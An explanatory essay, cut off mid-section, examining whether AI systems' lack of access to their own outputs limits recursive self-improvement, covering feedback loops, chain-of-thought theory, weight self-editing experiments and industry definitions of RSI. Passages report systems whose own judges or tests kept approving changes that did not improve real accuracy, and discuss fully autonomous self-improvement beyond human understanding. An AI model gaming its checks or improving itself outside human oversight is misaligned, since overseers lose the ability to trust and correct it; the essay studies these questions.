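# Does lack of access to its own outputs limit an AI system's recursive self-improvement?

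## The argument that self-improvement can go no faster than model generations

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems of its own line, and the improved system then makes further improvements. People's hopes and fears about it depend on its speed, which might keep increasing if each round produces a better improver. In *Does non-access to outputs prevent recursive self-improvement?*, posted on 10 April 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion forum on AI and rationality, Gunnar Zarncke (2022) observed that most large models don't seem to have access to their own outputs, such as the pictures or paragraphs they produce for users. Zarncke asked whether this prevents recursive self-improvement, or at least limits it to the pace at which new models replace old ones.

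The post is two short paragraphs long and drew no answers, but its examples are useful because they differ in whether and how a system's output returns to it. An image generator, the simplest example, turns a written description into a picture and starts on the next description with no trace of the last picture. A chatbot's reply stays in the conversation, but the model receives it again only when the person sends another message, so the exchange can go no faster than that person reads and types. If two chatbots are connected to each other, each model's output is the other's input, and the exchange runs as fast as the computers do. Cognitive architectures are programs that researchers build to imitate the organisation of human thought, with parts for things like memory and planning. According to Zarncke, most of these have access to what they have just produced.

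### What changes in a model, and when

An output that returns to a model changes the model itself only if it changes the weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between a network's simple processing units. In training, developers run the network on an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network gets something wrong. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the result, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check.

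Operation, which engineers call "inference", is the use of a trained model. The weights turn an input into an output and don't change, no matter how many conversations the model has. A new model generation is a model with newly trained weights that replaces the earlier one. The generation interval is the time between one generation coming into use and the next.

How much a model must change to count as a new generation is not fully settled. Developers often keep fine-tuning a model after release, or connect it to a database of recent facts, to avoid repeating all of pre-training. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers make such updates centrally, every few weeks to months, rather than after each conversation. Counting only the big pre-training runs therefore gives a much longer interval between generations than counting every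 update.

A model's weights could change between generations, but developers keep them fixed, partly for practical reasons. Training needs specialists, clusters of machines and a pipeline that ordinary use does not, and a network that learns new material can lose old material. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) emphasizes a different reason, the loss of certification. Between release and retirement, a model accumulates benchmark results, reviews by testers who try to make it misbehave, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off. These all apply to one exact set of weights, so they no longer describe the model once its weights change. If that is right, developers would have a reason to keep weights fixed even if the practical obstacles disappeared.

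### The picture the question was up against

The classic accounts of self-improvement were written long before any of this was standard practice. The best-known is by the British statistician I. J. Good. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good guessed that the first such machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones.

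Good's machine designs a successor rather than altering itself, and the successor designs another. His intelligence explosion therefore proceeds in generations, but his argument does not specify how long a generation lasts.

The idea of a machine that works directly on itself has a separate history. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) opens with a 1947 remark by Alan Turing about letting a machine alter its own instructions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later coined the term "seed AI", which LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. It might start with very little intelligence and reach or pass the human level after many rounds. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) places Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine in the same lineage. The Gödel machine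 is a design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has a proof that the change is worth making.

In the seed AI picture, the program and its output are both code, so the improved version is at work as soon as the output replaces the program. A large neural network is surrounded by software, but its abilities are in weights learned from examples rather than in written instructions. It can write excellent code without changing any of its own weights, and someone or something must first use that code in a training run. Zarncke's question is therefore a much more serious problem for the seed AI picture than for Good's.

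### Four premises and two conclusions

Zarncke asked a question and did not offer a proof. Anyone who wants to turn the question into an argument needs four premises:

1. Within a generation, no path leads from a model's outputs back to the model.
2. Self-improvement needs such a path.
3. The gain from each generation is limited.
4. The generation interval cannot shrink much.

The post offers two conclusions that might come out at the other end:

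- **Conclusion 1 (strong):** recursive self-improvement cannot happen.
- **Conclusion 2 (weak):** it can happen, but only at a limited speed, which the succession of model generations sets.

The post states something close to premise 1, though with a hedge ("don't seem to"), and premise 2 is what makes the question worth asking. Premises 3 and 4 appear nowhere in the post, but the argument needs them. Premises 1 and 2 alone imply only that improvement comes in steps, one per generation. They leave open how large each step is and how long a generation takes. If a single generation could bring an enormous gain, or if developers cut the interval from months to a day, improvement would still go no faster than generations, but that limit would not be reassuring. Premise 4 also has to rule out the possibility that the interval shrinks as models improve, since a model that is good at AI research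 could help its developers train the next one sooner.

Zarncke grants in a parenthesis that some of a model's outputs show up in the inputs of the next generation, which contradicts the strong conclusion raised in the same post. People publish text that a model wrote, developers collect text from the internet, and the next model trains on it. This path from a system's outputs to its successor is slow and nobody in particular steers it, but the strong conclusion depended on there being no path at all. One could reply that a successor is not the same "self", but this saves the conclusion only by definition, and it implies that Good's intelligence explosion isn't self-improvement either.

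A better reply is that a model's outputs may reach the next model without improving it, or may even make it worse. That may well be true of stray text that ends up on the internet. Developers now also use this path deliberately, though, by training models on synthetic data, which other programs generate, and by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that distillation cannot directly push the frontier forward, because it needs a teacher that already exists. But this concerns how much gain reaches the next model, which is the subject of premise 3. Someone who defends the strong conclusion this way no longer treats missing access as the obstacle, and needs an extreme form of premise 3 in which the gain is zero.

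The weak conclusion is easier to defend, but the post's own examples cast doubt on premise 1. Chatbots receive their earlier replies through a person, and connected models receive each other's replies without one. So if premise 1 means that outputs never come back as inputs, it is false for these systems, and was false in 2022. If it means that outputs never change the weights within a generation, it is very nearly true by definition, at least for someone who counts every new set of weights as a new generation. But premise 2 then becomes the stronger claim that a system cannot improve itself unless its weights change. A system with the same weights but better notes, tools or instructions might do better work, including work on AI. Much of the disagreement about the weak conclusion is over whether this counts as self-improvement, which is easy to miss if "access to outputs" stays undefined.

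### What would settle each premise

Premise 1 is a claim about how people build systems, so one working counterexample refutes it as a universal statement. There are many candidates. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) classified 393 of 1,250 recent papers as work on improvement during deployment. These cover models that revise their own answers, models that adjust their weights for a single query, and agents that rewrite the scaffold, the program that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory. Chen and colleagues warn that the number of papers measures research activity, not whether the methods work.

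On the narrower reading, where only changed weights matter, the most direct test is the experiment by Fan and colleagues. They gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a limited number of trial runs of itself, and they blocked every ordinary training method. Its best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had never seen. A model can therefore use its outputs to change its weights without a training run. But each session started from the original weights, so no improved model made the next improvement, and in five of the first eight sessions the model withdrew its edit and kept the original weights. Of three smaller models in the same family, one made no edit and the other two made edits that broke them. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) identifies the same lack of successive improvements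 in other work, where one system discards its adapted weights after every episode and another retrains from the base model each time. It proposes a procedure in which the current model writes the edit in every round.

The useful evidence on premise 2 comes from comparisons that hold the model constant and vary what it gets back. Chen and colleagues report an influential negative result, that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make their answers worse by trying. This doesn't refute premise 2, which says only that a path is necessary, but it suggests that access to outputs is not enough. The model also needs some sign of whether the output was good, from a verifier such as a software test, a proof checker or a human judge.

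Premise 3 needs measurements across generations, ideally on the same tests, that show above all whether a better model makes the next gain larger or smaller. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and treated it as open. Chen and colleagues conclude from the literature that open-ended self-improvement is limited for now by the need for outside checks, the degradation that can occur when models learn from their own outputs, and the supply of computing power. Published work, as they read it, therefore supports premise 3. They add that outsiders see only the work that the leading laboratories choose to publish, and an exception would appear first in those laboratories.

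Evidence on premise 4 would include release dates, training times, the other steps needed before a new model comes into use, and any legal delays. The available figures differ because they cover different processes. Pre-training takes weeks or months, and providers release updates every few weeks to months. The sessions behind the largest gains that Fan and colleagues report each took a few hours on a single graphics processor, and *Recursive Self-Editing* calls each round of edits a "generation". If that usage is fair, the interval between generations has already shrunk a great deal, though so far only for gains of a few percentage points.

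## What counts as a feedback loop

Zarncke asked whether models have "access to their outputs", a phrase that could cover anything from a chatbot that rereads its last reply to a laboratory that trains its next model on the last one's work. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with things like autopilots and ovens, has terms for telling such arrangements apart. The LessWrong post *Dangers of closed loop AI* explains that in an open-loop system, the inputs don't depend on the outputs. In a closed-loop or feedback system, some of the output returns as input.

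To make this exact, suppose that an AI system works in steps, and let its state $s_t$ include everything that determines its next output: the weights, the scaffold, any saved notes, and the input now in front of the model. Then

$$y_t = f(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = g(s_t, y_t, e_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the output and $e_t$ is whatever comes in from outside and would have come in anyway, such as the day's news. There is a feedback loop if $g$ really depends on $y_t$, so that a different output would have led to a different later state. In words, a feedback loop is a path by which what a system produces later changes what that system, or its successor, receives or is. The loop delay is the time from producing an output to the moment it has changed the system that produces the next one.

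Retraining a model creates a feedback loop only if the model's past outputs affect its new training data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) discusses lenders whose models get repayment data only for people who received loans. This is a loop because the model's past decisions shape the data for its next version. If repayment data came in regardless of the model's decisions, the model could still improve with every retraining, but there would be no loop. Pagan and colleagues call this an "open-loop system with memory". A language model that its developer retrains every few months on text written only by people would be in the same position. Even if it got much better from one generation to the next, that would not be self-improvement.

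One commenter on *Dangers of closed loop AI* wanted a stricter definition, under which a language model whose text goes back into its own input is merely "autoregressive", and the loop is closed only if some evaluation of the output comes back too. That definition is sensible for asking whether a system can correct itself. But premise 1 is that within a generation no path leads from a model's outputs back to the model, and any such path refutes it, even one that carries no evaluation. It seems better to keep the wide definition of feedback and include evaluation in the definition of improvement.

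### How loops differ

Feedback loops differ in what they return, which may be text, training data, code or a research finding (for example, that a training method works). They also differ in what they change, which may be the context (the text the model has in front of it), the scaffold, the weights or the successor. An operational loop returns outputs as inputs, notes or tools while the weights stay fixed. A training loop uses outputs to change the weights. In a human-mediated loop, people select, check or act on the outputs before they affect the system. A training loop can also be human-mediated, as when staff pick which of a model's answers go into the next training set.

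Feedback loops differ in how much people are involved. Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish loops in which a person reviews each change, loops in which an automatic signal such as a software test judges each change while people audit the outcome, and loops with no human review. They place nearly all of the work they surveyed in the middle group. If a person must approve every change, the loop delay can't be shorter than the time approval takes. Auditing the results later doesn't impose this limit.

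A loop can also be partly automatic. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses an update rule much like the one above, but splits each round into proposing candidate changes, selecting one, and writing it into the system. A company could have a model propose the changes and have its staff select one and write it in.

Finally, changes differ in how long they last. Chen, Wang and Qu observe that a revised answer disappears when the episode ends, that weights adapted during use last for a session, and that changes to the scaffold accumulate indefinitely. A lasting change doesn't have to wait for the next generation, because a system can save a note in a second and still be using it a year later.

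### Feedback, self-improvement and recursion

Feedback requires only that a system's output affect the system later. For self-improvement, that effect must also last and make the system better. For recursive self-improvement, it must make the system better at improving itself, and the improved system must then make further improvements.

Spending more computation on one answer is the standard example of feedback without lasting improvement. Suppose a model drafts a proof, criticises the draft, and rewrites it fifty times. Each draft is the input to the next, and the last might be far better than the first, but the next user gets the same model. *递归自我改进* ("Recursive Self-Improvement", 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, excludes such cases because later runs inherit nothing. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* also excludes ordinary retrying. The case would be different if the developer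 saved the finished proof for the model to consult, or trained the model on it.

A loop's own signal may wrongly indicate that a change helps, so the loop can keep changes that don't make the system better at its intended task. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while its accuracy on hidden answers stayed the same. The paper also cites a robotics study in which changes to the robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the target task.

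Recursion is harder still to establish. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that a fixed procedure can keep producing better versions of a system "without anything recursive happening". They require that what the system keeps from earlier improvements makes its next revision better, and that the improver, the part that does the revising, uses its gains to help produce its own next improvement. The system in *Compile Once, Run Cheap* fails this test, as the paper points out. A model wrote a package of robot skills and repeatedly rewrote it using the previous version and its test results. The recursion was "over the artifact, not over the author", because the package could improve from round to round while the model's weights, prompts and tools stayed the same.

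Final scores can't show that an improver has improved, because a later improver also starts from a better system. Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend a swap test, which gives the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then compares the successors they produce. They read 114 studies in full, 90 of which described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Twenty-six claimed a better improver, and 4 of these had run the comparison from identical starting points with matched budgets. Most of these claims therefore rest on comparisons that can't separate the effect of a better improver from that of a better starting system or a larger budget.

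*It's not that hard to build recursively self-improving AI*, another LessWrong post, describes a program that a programmer could have written in the 1970s. It generates other programs at random, keeps the better ones, and applies the same search to itself, scoring each version by how quickly it finds improvements. Such a program might satisfy any reasonable definition of recursive self-improvement and still make almost no progress, so the size of the gains (premise 3) matters at least as much as the definition.

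### Five hard cases

| Case | What returns | What it changes | Who or what closes the loop | Loop delay | Does the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Heat | Its next temperature reading | The room | Minutes | No |
| Recommender trained on clicks it caused | Clicks | Its weights | Users and the developer | Until the next retraining | Yes |
| Image model whose pictures developers scrape | Pictures | The successor's weights | People who post pictures, and developers | Until the next generation | Yes |
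| Two chatbots talking | Text | Each other's context | The program that connects them | Seconds | Until the conversation ends |
| Laboratory whose staff use a model to write training code | Code | The training process, then the successor | Staff | Perhaps a day for the code, a generation for the weights | Yes |

The thermostat, the easiest case, has feedback but will follow the same rule tomorrow as today. Its feedback also pushes the temperature back towards the setting, which shows that a loop can produce stability rather than explosive growth. A smarter thermostat might record how long the room takes to warm up and start heating earlier the next morning. That would be modest self-improvement, but the way it learns would stay the same.

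The recommender's weights do change, so the training loop is real, but they might change for the worse. Pagan and colleagues note that how long someone looks at an item depends on what the recommender showed them, and the news articles it promotes can shift the opinions it is meant to predict. In another of their examples, a speech recogniser works poorly for non-native speakers, who stop using it. Its later training data then come only from native speakers, and it gets even worse for the people who left.

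Zarncke gave image generators as an example of systems without access to their outputs, which is nearly right while they run. However, a user who dislikes a picture will often rewrite the description, so the output changes the next input. By the definition above, this is a feedback loop, though it runs through a human and does not change the model.

Scraping the pictures into the successor's training data is also a feedback loop, since the successor would have been slightly different without them. The size of the difference depends on how much of the data they make up. Whether the difference is an improvement depends on selection. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a model's outputs supply plenty of material, but not the criterion that turns change into improvement. People supply a weak criterion when they post only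 the pictures they like.

*Applications of Dynamical Systems in Engineering* (2013) describes feedback as two systems that influence each other, with the output of each serving as the input of the other. Two connected chatbots fit this definition. Someone who watched only one of them would just see a model receiving and answering messages. The loop includes both chatbots, so whether there is a loop can depend on where the observer draws the system's boundary.

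The laboratory is the case with the most at stake. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company was merging into its codebase as of May 2026. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Builds AI*, their report on an expert workshop, that some observers see such use as the early stages of the loop that Good described, while others find it as mundane as the switch from paper to spreadsheets, or from machine code to modern programming languages. If the model's code ends up in the run that trains its successor, there is certainly a loop. But there is also a loop when engineers use a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, to build the next compiler. Both camps can accept that the loop exists, but they disagree about whether its gains will grow.

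### Rival definitions in 2026

AI companies disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement, or RSI. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, reports that some companies count any feedback from AI on model improvement, while others reserve the term for AI that does the work fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the AP that a kind of RSI has been going on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said that "every successive model is built by the one before it", which fits the broader definition, but added that the process was not yet fully automated, as the narrower one requires.

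Anthropic has used both meanings. *When AI builds itself* applies the term to an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says the company is "not there yet". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder quoted by Béchard in *Scientific American*, similarly distinguished "self-improving AI" from AI that improves "bits of the next AI".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) defines it as the use of AI models to improve the next generation of AI models, in a passage that Lifland (2026) reproduces in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. At one end are things that AI companies have done for years, such as using models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips or to write code for filtering data. At the other end is "full RSI", in which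 a model builds its successor and that successor builds another, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks that full RSI may be possible soon and that no company should do it. He calls for speed limits to prevent it, and proposes drawing a line somewhere between the two ends by requiring a waiting period before new models may help build their successors.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes "progress toward RSI" but defines neither that phrase nor "aligned, full RSI", which the company admits it does not yet know how to reach safely. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) complained that the document "doesn't even bother to expand the acronym".

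These definitions all depend on how much people still do. Technical papers tend to disagree instead about what has to improve. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires a system to take part in modifying itself, keep the changes, and use the revised version in later improvement. The revised version might be better at improving, which is the appeal of the idea, but the definition doesn't require it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces a stricter definition to Yudkowsky, for whom the system's capacity to improve must itself expand. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) requires a retained change to alter how the next improvement comes about.

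Whether improvement builds on itself is a separate question from how much people are involved. An AI system could build a hundred successors with no human help, none of them any better at AI research than the first. People and models working together could also get steadily better at improving models while a person approved every step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) usefully applies "recursive improvement" to any process in which each cycle adds to the capacity for further improvement, and adds the word "autonomous" when there is little human direction.

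A single scale blurs the distinction. Huxiu's article sets out five levels, from research led by people to a complete loop that also improves its own ability to improve. Systems modify their own scaffolds at level 2 and their own weights or training at level 3. The article places most current evidence at level 2 and some at level 3, and warns that the scale is not an industry standard. A weight edit that gains a few percentage points on one test ranks above a rewritten scaffold that gains twenty-five on another.

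### Where the "self" ends

The word "self" is also unclear. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what it refers to, since something has to generate the signal that guides improvement and something has to change that signal. Salvaggio compares a fully enclosed recursive system to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, looping the sound until it breaks up into noise. The main evidence is a study from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished conference papers and had human researchers grade the results. The agents could build the machinery for an experiment but did not change course when an approach had obviously failed.

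The microphone comparison fits some loops much better than others. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors* distinguishes a system that needs little human labour from one that is "epistemically closed", meaning that its training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from the same family of models, with no independent signal of correctness. Only the closed kind should end in noise. A program that learns chess by playing against itself can run unattended for weeks, but it is not closed, because the rules of chess determine who won. This distinction does not settle Salvaggio's question, though, because identifying a signal as coming from outside the system requires first defining where the system ends.

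In a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that as researchers automate one research task after another, AI technology can improve recursively without any agent that transforms itself. He described this improvement as "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents". If he is right, an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on what we count as part of the model. We still have to define the model to assess Premise 1, because "back to the model" has no definite meaning otherwise.

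Suppose first that the self is one set of weights. If the path has to change the model, premise 1 is true by definition, because changed weights would be a different self. That would not reassure someone worried about Good's machines.

If the self is a model together with its scaffold, premise 1 is false, because such a system may start working differently within a day without any change to its weights.

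Zarncke's speed limit fits best if the self is a line of models. Outputs that reach the successor's training data or training code are then feedback within a single self. If no important output returns sooner, the loop delay is at least as long as the wait for the next generation. Premise 1 allows these slow paths because it rules out only paths within a generation. Outputs that return sooner, through a conversation or the scaffold, contradict it unless one counts only changes to the weights.

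If the self is a whole company, premise 1 is false again, though for a fairly trivial reason: a model's code and findings change the company's tools and experiments from one day to the next. Companies were improving their own work long before they had AI, so "self-improvement" in this sense is nothing new. But the wide boundary includes an effect that the narrower ones leave out. A model that speeds up its company's experiments could bring the next generation forward without any change to its own weights, and in that case the generation interval depends partly on the loop it was supposed to limit.

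## Outputs that return as inputs while a model runs

When Zarncke asked the question in April 2022, premise 1 was already false of language models that write text in the usual way, because they receive their own output as input while they write. A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token that could come next, and the program that runs the model picks one. The program adds this token to the end of the text and runs the model on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

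Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write the rule down formally. Let $x$ be the original text, let $f$ give the next token for any text, and let the dot stand for adding a token at the end. Then

$$f^0(x) = x, \qquad f^{k+1}(x) = f^k(x) \cdot f(f^k(x))$$

After $k$ steps, the model's input is the original text plus the $k$ tokens it has produced. A different token at any step would have changed the input to every later step, so this meets the definition of a feedback loop. It is an operational loop because the weights stay the same throughout.

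The human limits how fast a person and a chatbot can exchange messages, but during a 300-word reply the model's output returns as input about 400 times without anyone typing. By 2022, researchers were also using this loop deliberately. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 2021 paper for the "scratchpad" and a 2022 paper for the "chain of thought", two names for intermediate working that a model writes before its answer.

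A chatbot's finished replies return to it as inputs, just as its partial sentences do. So even if only finished work counts as output, premise 1 holds only if the path has to lead back to the weights.

### Image generators

Zarncke's point about image generators is right only about finished pictures, at least for diffusion models such as DALL·E 2, which OpenAI announced in the same month. To build a diffusion model, developers add random noise to pictures and train a network to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, a program starts with only noise. The network estimates the noise to remove, using the written description as a guide. The program removes part of the estimated noise and gives the slightly cleaner picture back to the network. After tens or hundreds of rounds, a clean picture is left.

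Each round's output becomes the next round's input, so this is also a feedback loop. The loop ends when the picture is finished, and the next request starts from fresh noise.

How much such a loop can add depends on the number of rounds. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) discusses diffusion models for text, which fill in a passage over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. If developers fix the number of rounds in advance, these models have the same theoretical limits as a model that answers at once. If the number grows with the length of the problem, the rounds can substitute for a chain of thought.

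### What a model gains by rereading its own steps

Rereading a token helps a model, even though the model computed the token itself, because each run allows only a limited number of steps in sequence. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers in which each layer uses only results from the layer below. A transformer with 50 layers can do an enormous amount of work in parallel, but only about 50 rounds of work one after another, no matter how long the text is. A token that returns as input enters at the bottom layer, so the next run can build on it with another 50 rounds. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero.

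The standard example is a shell game. Suppose five identical cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 1, and someone reads out a list of swaps, such as positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. The ball goes to position 3, then to 5, and the next swap leaves it there. A model that writes down the position after every swap needs only the last position and the next swap to write each new line, so even a small network could do this for a very long list.

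A model that must answer at once has to combine all the swaps inside its layers. It could combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million, so extra layers help a lot, but for any fixed number of layers, some lists are too long. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out that any rearrangement is a series of swaps, so the example covers all rearrangements.

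With two cups, a network can take a shortcut by counting the swaps in parallel. If the number is even, the ball is back where it started. Shortcuts also exist for three and four cups, but nobody has found one for five.

Complexity theory makes this precise. TC⁰ is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length and each gate can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. It is a rough theoretical model of neural networks, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2025). NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length but limits each gate to two inputs. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, explain that tracking five objects is "NC¹-complete", meaning that every other problem in NC¹ reduces to it. A shortcut for five cups would therefore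 prove that TC⁰ equals NC¹. Theorists widely believe that the two classes differ, but He and colleagues still listed this as unproved in September 2026.

Merrill and Sabharwal asked how the power of a transformer grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length $n$ | What transformers can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Whether the number of swaps is even |
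| About $\log n$ | Nothing outside L, the problems that need only about $\log n$ of memory | No known problem where these tokens help |
| About $n$ | At least everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise | Five cups and $n$ swaps |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | Systems of linear equations |

Using a slightly different idealised transformer, Li and colleagues proved the stronger negative result that $\log n$ tokens add nothing to what the model can compute. A chain this short has so few possible values that a wide network can try them all in parallel. A chain must therefore grow faster than $\log n$ to be useful.

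Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the precision of the model's numbers grows with the logarithm of the text length. The abilities in the last two rows also require an idealised form of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer looks up earlier tokens) and a small change to how the network rescales its numbers. The upper limits hold without those two changes. The claim that five cups need a chain also assumes the unproved conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. If the precision is constant instead, a single pass can't even tell whether a long string has an even number of ones, and the proof of this doesn't need any such conjecture.

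Writing tokens also doesn't help every kind of network. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) considers a design that compresses everything it has read into a small memory. This design fails at the paper's task no matter how many tokens it writes after the prompt, whereas a transformer can go back to the original text.

The last row of the table matters for the strong version of premise 2, which says that self-improvement needs a path from outputs back to the model and that the weights must change. Merrill and Sabharwal prove the result in that row by constructing a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, using one token per step. Some Turing machines can run any program written on their tape, so one fixed set of weights could run any program in its context, given enough tokens. Fixed weights therefore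 don't limit what a system can do, at least in principle, because better text can take the place of better weights.

This is a claim about weights that exist mathematically. As Merrill and Sabharwal admit, it doesn't follow that training will find them.

### How trained models behave

The experiments fit the theory closely for small models. Li and colleagues trained transformers to follow rearrangements of five objects, and without a chain of thought the models mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. A study by He and colleagues used the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. Without a chain of thought, a 2-layer model could follow about 8 rearrangements in a row, a 4-layer model about 30, and an 8-layer model about 110. With one, a 4-layer model correctly followed sequences of every length tested, up to 128.

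They then let the trained model write its chain, replaced the chain with meaningless filler, and asked for the answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected by chance. The filler took up space in the input as the chain had, so the model needed the content of its own output, not just a longer text. Models that wrote down only some of the intermediate results also did no better than chance.

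Larger models trained on ordinary text use this loop much less reliably. He et al. gave the same problem in words to Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. With its full chain, it was right 62% of the time for 4 rearrangements and 29% for 8. On longer lists it scored at most 7.5%, even though recording each state in the chain would have solved them all.

Developers have put much effort into making models better at using their own output as input. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, often through rewards for correct final answers. Writing this chain is a form of test-time computation, which means using more computing power when running a model rather than when training it. Other forms include making many attempts at a problem and choosing among them, or running several copies that exchange messages.

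To measure how much the chain contributes on mathematics problems, He and colleagues took four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and again replaced their chains with filler. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, and Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder American contest. Without their chains, the models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500, and the largest did best. Larger models could evidently do more in a single pass, but removing the chain lowered their accuracy by about as much as it did for smaller models.

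The answers also appear gradually. When He and colleagues kept only the first quarter of Qwen3-32B's chains of thought on the AIME problems, the model got 13% right. It got 33% right with the first half and 60% with the first three quarters. Each score was slightly below the share of problems for which the kept part already contained the answer, so the model was mostly copying an answer it had written earlier.

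### An 88-hour run

These chains are short compared with what the leading laboratories now run. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a system of AI agents answered a question that mathematicians had asked for about 90 years, which is whether a smooth motion can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The agents proved that a suitable smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can make the fluid's speed grow without bound in a finite time. They reached this result about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

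The successful group had around 10,000 agents running at once. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages. In all, the work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, and OpenAI researchers put the cost of running so many agents in the millions of dollars, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

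If 10,000 agents ran the whole time, each produced roughly 13 million tokens, at about 40 a second, and sent a message about every 20 minutes. Each agent therefore mostly received its own text, which returned as input after about a fortieth of a second, compared with weeks or months between model generations.

This loop does not account for the whole result, because new weights and people were also involved. People added a second loop by giving the agents' outputs back to them as inputs. OpenAI's staff first gave the agents several Millennium problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, about fluids without viscosity (the Euler equations), in roughly 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later, the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each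 group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the effort, so the weights did not stay fixed for all 88 hours. If each new set of weights counts as a generation, the agents changed generations partway through a single task. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents' work on the problem went into that training. OpenAI doesn't report a comparable run without the switch, so readers can't tell how much the new weights contributed.

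### Whether models can correct themselves

A long run is only useful if the system can recover from its mistakes. If each step of an argument has a 99% chance of being right, mistakes are independent, and none are corrected, then an argument of 100 steps is right 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 tries. The agents in the Navier–Stokes run wrote millions of tokens each. Not every token is a step that matters, but the agents could hardly have made progress without some way to catch errors.

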